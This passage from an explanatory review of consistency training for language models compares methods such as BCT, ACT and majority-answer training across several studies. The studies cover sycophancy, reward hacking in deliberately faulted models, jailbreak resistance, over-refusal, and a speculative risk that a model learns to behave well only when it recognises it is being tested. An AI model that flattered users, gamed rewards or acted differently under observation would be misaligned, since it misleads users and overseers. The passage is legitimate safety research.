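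$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and about 0.046 for wordings A and B.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses the model's own response as the target. The model first answers a clean prompt, and training then makes that answer y more likely after a changed version of the prompt:

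$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{changed}}, y_{<t})$$

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on hidden states instead of answers. It reduces the squared distance between the hidden states h for the changed prompt and those that the original model, with parameters θ₀, produced for the clean one. The average runs over layers l and token positions t:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{changed}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\right\rVert^2$$

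The last method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Pres and colleagues propose using φ as the reward. They also suggest holding one response fixed and training only the other, which is similar to BCT.

The table shows where each method would tend to take the planet example.

| Method | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Mixed paraphrases, with Jupiter as the target | Both wordings move towards Jupiter |
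| Divergence penalty alone | Both wordings give Jupiter the same probability, perhaps 45% |
| BCT with A as the clean prompt | B moves towards Jupiter |
| BCT with B as the clean prompt | A moves towards Saturn |
| ACT with A as the clean prompt | B moves towards 60% for Jupiter |
| Reward for agreement alone | Both wordings end at Saturn |

Unlike the divergence penalty, the agreement reward pushes the model toward certainty. The penalty falls to zero once the model gives Jupiter a 45% probability under both wordings, even though two sampled answers would then agree only about half the time. The reward keeps rising until the model is certain, so it could make the model overconfident as well as consistent.

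### A controlled comparison

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, compared several methods on the same data. The thesis used the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B, before any instruction training. Sadrieh trained them on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Each dataset had 4 to 15 templates written by people. The main score measured how much of the right answer's word sequence appeared in the reply.

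Sadrieh first asked how much of the variability comes from templates that are good or bad for every item. For each test, the thesis compares the spread in average scores with the gap between the best and worst score on a single item, averaged over items:

$$\text{interaction share} = 1 - \frac{\text{spread}}{\text{average gap per item}}$$

In the earlier table of four items and four wordings, the spread was 0 and the average gap was 0.5, so the interaction share would be 100%. Across the real models and tests, the share averaged 54%, so by this measure slightly more than half of the variability per item came from particular pairings of template and item. Picking a better template cannot remove that part. The share was about 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on almost everything, and over 70% on WiC, a test of word meanings. It is a ratio of gaps, not variances, so it can't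 be compared with a brittleness share. It also treats an item that fails with one template out of 15 the same as one that fails with seven.

The thesis then looked at why training on several wordings might not make a model's responses consistent. Each wording produces its own gradient, here meaning the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the loss. At least two wordings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B and 63% in Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of their length.

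That is less conflict than chance would produce. Datasets had about five comparable templates on average, and if five wordings pushed each parameter up or down at random, 94% of parameters would have a conflict. The gradients mostly pointed the same way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54.

Sadrieh's remedy is to merge the gradients differently. For each wording, the software discards the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries. Then, for each parameter, it finds whether the positive or negative entries have the larger total size and averages only the entries with that sign. If three wordings give +3, +1 and −2 for a parameter, the ordinary average is 0.67, but the merged value is 2, the average of +3 and +1. A variant discards entries at random instead.

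Merging nearly halved the variance per item on the two small models. It reduced accuracy somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B but was among the most accurate methods on Qwen3 0.6B. The advantage disappeared on the two 8B models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adds small matrices to the network and trains only those, and suggests that gradients of such matrices cannot be merged one parameter at a time. That may be right, but these models were also larger, so the comparison cannot show whether LoRA or size was responsible.

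The measure of variance can also improve when a method makes a model consistently wrong, because it covers only items that the model gets right with at least one template. If the model got an item right with some templates before training and gets it wrong with all of them afterwards, that item drops out of the average. Sadrieh examined six items on which Llama 3.2 1B had been especially inconsistent. After merging, the model gave the same answer with every template on four of them, and on at least one it was wrong every time.

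Simply shuffling all the paraphrases into the training data was better for accuracy. It raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on a single template, but did not reliably reduce the variance per item. The models trained on several templates also trained for several times as many steps, although early trials suggested that longer training alone did not help.

The divergence penalty gave the most erratic results. It was the best method on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on one template. On the Llama models, it worked as intended for familiar tasks and templates, making the output distributions for different wordings more alike than any other method did. This advantage disappeared on new tasks with new templates. The rank correlation between divergence and variance per item was about 0.7 on the familiar data and close to zero on the new data.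 Sadrieh tuned the penalty's weight on only one model, so better tuning might have helped the others.

Aligning hidden states did not help much either. CoIN trains a model to have similar hidden states for two wordings of the same item and dissimilar ones for different items. The original version acts on the last token of the answer, and it barely changed the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model answers. Sadrieh moved the target to the end of the prompt and retrained the two small models. The hidden states for different wordings then clustered strongly by meaning, but the answers became no steadier, and the average score fell by 0.4 points on one model and 4.4 on the other. This weakens the idea that developers can make a model steady just by making its hidden states similar for equivalent prompts.

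No method came close to removing sensitivity to the template. The gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model.

### Learning from the majority answer

If a model gives the same answer in most wordings, that answer is more likely than the others to be right. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use this to train without an answer key. The model answers each item in V wordings. If more than half give the same answer c, training makes c more likely in all of them:

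$$L = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log p_\theta(c \mid x_v)$$

If no answer has a majority, training skips the item. For wordings where the model gave a different answer or chose c with low confidence, further terms pull its output distributions towards those for the wordings where it chose c most confidently. With only wordings A and B of the planet question, the model's answers would be tied one to one and it would learn nothing. If there were five wordings and the model answered Saturn to three of them, it would learn the wrong answer.

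Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of 11 datasets, which Sadrieh later used as tests. They measured agreement as the chance that two random wordings of an item get the same answer, and task performance with F1, a score out of 100 that combines false alarms and misses. On average, agreement rose by 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gains were 14.2 and 8.0 points. The averages include some failures, as these results for the Qwen model show.

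| Test | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 (whether a claim follows from a text) | 52.3 | 78.9 | 39.2 | 58.4 |
| StoryCloze (endings of stories) | 85.2 | 97.3 | 85.4 | 96.3 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.3 | 75.2 | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 85.0 | 87.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |

On WSC and WiC, the model's answers became slightly more consistent across wordings but slightly less accurate. The majority answer on these tests was often wrong to begin with. Majority voting therefore meets the first two premises only where the model is already fairly good at the task.

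Most of the gain came from the majority answer rather than from matching distributions. Without the matching terms, agreement rose by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4, almost the same as with them. Swarm distillation, an earlier method that only matches distributions between pairs of wordings, left agreement 0.4 points lower than before training. Together with Sadrieh's results, this suggests that models benefit more from a shared target answer than from being trained to give similar probabilities.

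The evidence on new wordings is better here than for the divergence penalty. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on 5 or 10 templates and tested it on others, agreement and F1 generally improved. Training on one dataset also made the model agree with itself more on a different dataset in 64 of 80 combinations, and the average gain across all 80 was 7.5 points. However, the researchers did not use the three datasets with the weakest results for training in this test, which probably raised that average. They also scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options. This method works poorly with some templates, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to expect an answer in the right form.

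### Ignoring opinions and jailbreaks

BCT and ACT have mostly been used for larger changes to a prompt, where someone adds text that should not affect the response. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two cases in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In one, the user asks a multiple-choice question and says they prefer a wrong answer. In the other, a harmful request is placed inside a jailbreak, which is text, such as a role-play, meant to get round a refusal. In both cases the model usually responds well to the prompt without the added text, so that response can be used as the training target.

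The models were four of Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. Before training, the researchers checked whether matching hidden states could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B on questions with a suggested wrong answer and overwrote its hidden states with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

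ACT trains the model to produce such states by itself. Matching every token position made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues matched only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. This works when an opinion is placed in front of a question, but much less well for paraphrases, because two wordings of a question may end with little more than a question mark in common.

Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, and BCT did so without lowering accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions. On the two 27B models, accuracy rose by about two standard errors. Training on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of fresh ones from the model itself gave worse results in almost every comparison.

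BCT also protected against jailbreaks better than ACT did. Training on refusals could easily make a model refuse too much, so the researchers chose their training settings by a score that combined resistance to jailbreaks with the share of harmless requests answered. ACT barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to other parts of the network. One new method matches the attention weights, and another matches the states inside the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the table, which shows some of their results, the pull is the increase, in percentage points, in how often a model picks a wrong answer when the user suggests it. The last three columns show what percentage of 100 harmful requests from the ClearHarm test the model answered.

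| Model | Pull before | After BCT | After ACT | After attention matching | Harmful answered before | After BCT | After attention matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6 | 41.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 51 | 61 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7 | 17.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 49 | 51 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 35 | 27 | 31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.2 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.9 | 33.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 36 | 34 | 30 |

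ACT and attention matching almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer, and MMLU accuracy stayed within 2 points of its original level. BCT reduced the effect much less than it had in Irpan and colleagues' experiments. The reason is unclear, though Gautam and colleagues used LoRA and different training data.

Attention matching halved the share of harmful requests that the Gemma models answered, but raised it from 6% to 27% in Qwen3 4B. With 100 requests, most of the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance, but the increase in Qwen3 4B is too large for that.

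The gains were also smaller on less familiar prompts. After ACT, the pull on Gemma 3 27B was under 1 point for held-out questions of the kind used in training. On a separate sycophancy test from Anthropic, where 50% means no sycophancy, the model's rate fell only from 92% to 81%. The third premise therefore seems to hold for new questions with similar additions, but much less for sycophancy in a different form.

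Training a model to behave consistently in one situation can also change what it does in another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The training worked, but the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

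### When the clean response is already wrong

The strongest empirical objection to consistency training is that BCT and ACT train a model to copy whatever it does on the clean prompt, including its faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute by applying seven consistency methods to 108 models that they had deliberately given a fault.

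To make a model sycophantic, researchers fine-tuned it on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The model then tended to confirm wrong answers too. Other models learned to exploit loopholes in their tasks, which is called reward hacking. The table gives the average change in the rate of each fault after consistency training, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

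| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT increased sycophancy in 90% of runs, while BCT's effect varied too much between runs to be statistically significant. Africa and Mani suggest that pressure to be consistent can strengthen sycophancy because sycophantic responses follow a stable pattern of validation and praise. They suggest that the same pressure disrupts reward hacking because it takes many forms that vary from one response to the next.

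This is compatible with the results of Irpan and colleagues, whose models were mostly not sycophantic on clean prompts and so had good behaviour to copy. In a comparison on Llama 3.1, methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base versions but lowered it by 0.2 points in instruction-tuned ones. A developer should therefore correct a model's responses to clean prompts before training it to respond consistently.

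Consistency training also weakened refusals, which it was not meant to change. On StrongREJECT, a test that scores help with harmful requests from 0 to 1, the faulty models' average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. The score is still low, but a developer who certified a model's refusals before such training would have to test them again.

### Training for the right differences too

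Pres and colleagues anticipate several objections to making consistency a general goal. One is that researchers have often built desirable structure into models by hand, and larger, more general models have then overtaken them. Pres and colleagues reply that their proposal constrains a model's behaviour and leaves its architecture alone. That answers part of the objection, but Sadrieh's comparison strengthens it, because simply shuffling paraphrases usually matched or beat the purpose-built penalties.

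A more speculative objection is that strong pressure to be consistent in every situation might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, because that could be an efficient way to stay consistent. The model could then become better at recognising when it is being tested, and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues accept this risk but expect that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately would be easier to audit. Training on paraphrases of exam questions puts far less of this pressure on a model than the full programme would.

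Pres and colleagues acknowledge that the training could push a model towards overly cautious replies. They also accept that consistency may reduce a model's useful flexibility, and call the size of that loss an open question. For prompt sensitivity, the second risk is the more pressing one, because a model could respond alike even when a change in wording should change its answer.

Some evidence suggests that this training does not make a model's hidden states alike for all prompts. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Hejabi and colleagues compared hidden states before and after training. The states for items with the same right answer moved closer together, while the two answer groups moved slightly further apart. But this is only one kind of task, and its items with different answers usually differ in many words, so the result is little evidence of what happens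 to two prompts that differ only in "now" and "not".

The framework of Pres and colleagues can cover such pairs, because φ can also require responses to differ. In one of their examples, the model's verdicts on two contradictory statements should also contradict each other. In the bridge example, φ would be −1 if the model gave the same answer for "now open" and "not open".

Adding contrast pairs to the training data would therefore protect the fourth premise but somewhat weaken the first. A developer training on paraphrases needs to know only that two prompts mean the same thing, while one training on contrast pairs also has to know that the change in meaning changes the right response. Otmakhova and colleagues found that adding negations to test items changed the right response only about half the time.
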